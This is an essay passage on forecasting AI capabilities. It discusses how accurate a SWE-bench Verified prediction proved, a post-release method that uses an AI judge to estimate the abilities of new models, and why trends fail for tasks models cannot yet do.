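Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high, which is a good result for a prediction made most of a year ahead. It was less accurate as a forecast of gain, because it implied a rise of 25 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62%, and the actual rise was 19.

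*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets a different kind of standard because its method uses the new model's own work. An AI judge compares how new and older models solved easy questions that they all got right, and the method uses these comparisons to estimate how well the new model will do on harder ones. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed each new model was as capable as the average model of the previous half-year. That baseline is weak because new models are usually better than older ones, and a trend line would have been harder to beat.

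The method also failed when a new type of model appeared. In early 2025, its squared error on mathematics was 0.24 for three models of the older type but 6.20 for five of the first reasoning models, whose abilities it badly underestimated. A forecast based on verification could fail in the same way if it relies on a relationship between a model's ability to judge answers and its successor's gains that held only for earlier models. The method itself can't replace a forecast made before release, because it needs the new model's answers. But once a model is out, the method may be a better guide to that model's abilities than anything measured on its predecessor.

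### Tasks that models cannot do yet

Trends are least helpful where the current model always fails, because a model can score zero whether it is close to succeeding or nowhere near it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level but fails for tasks it can't do at all. One of his examples is a 2016 table of what AI could do, which did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Within a decade, these were some of AI's best-known abilities. For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil recommends reasoning from how much training data exists, how much it costs to get a reward signal, and what computation the human brain needs.

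His examples are good evidence against extrapolating over a decade, but weaker evidence about the next release, which may be only months away. His alternative is also better at suggesting which tasks AI will eventually master than when. How easily a reward signal can be obtained is close to what Wei means by checkability.

Verification skill could still be informative here, because a model can judge answers that people have written even if it never produces a correct one itself. If it judges answers to some of these impossible tasks much better than others, a forecaster could predict that its successors will solve those tasks sooner. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the signal may be weak, since Zhou and colleagues found that models of very different ability judged answers to the hardest problems about equally well.
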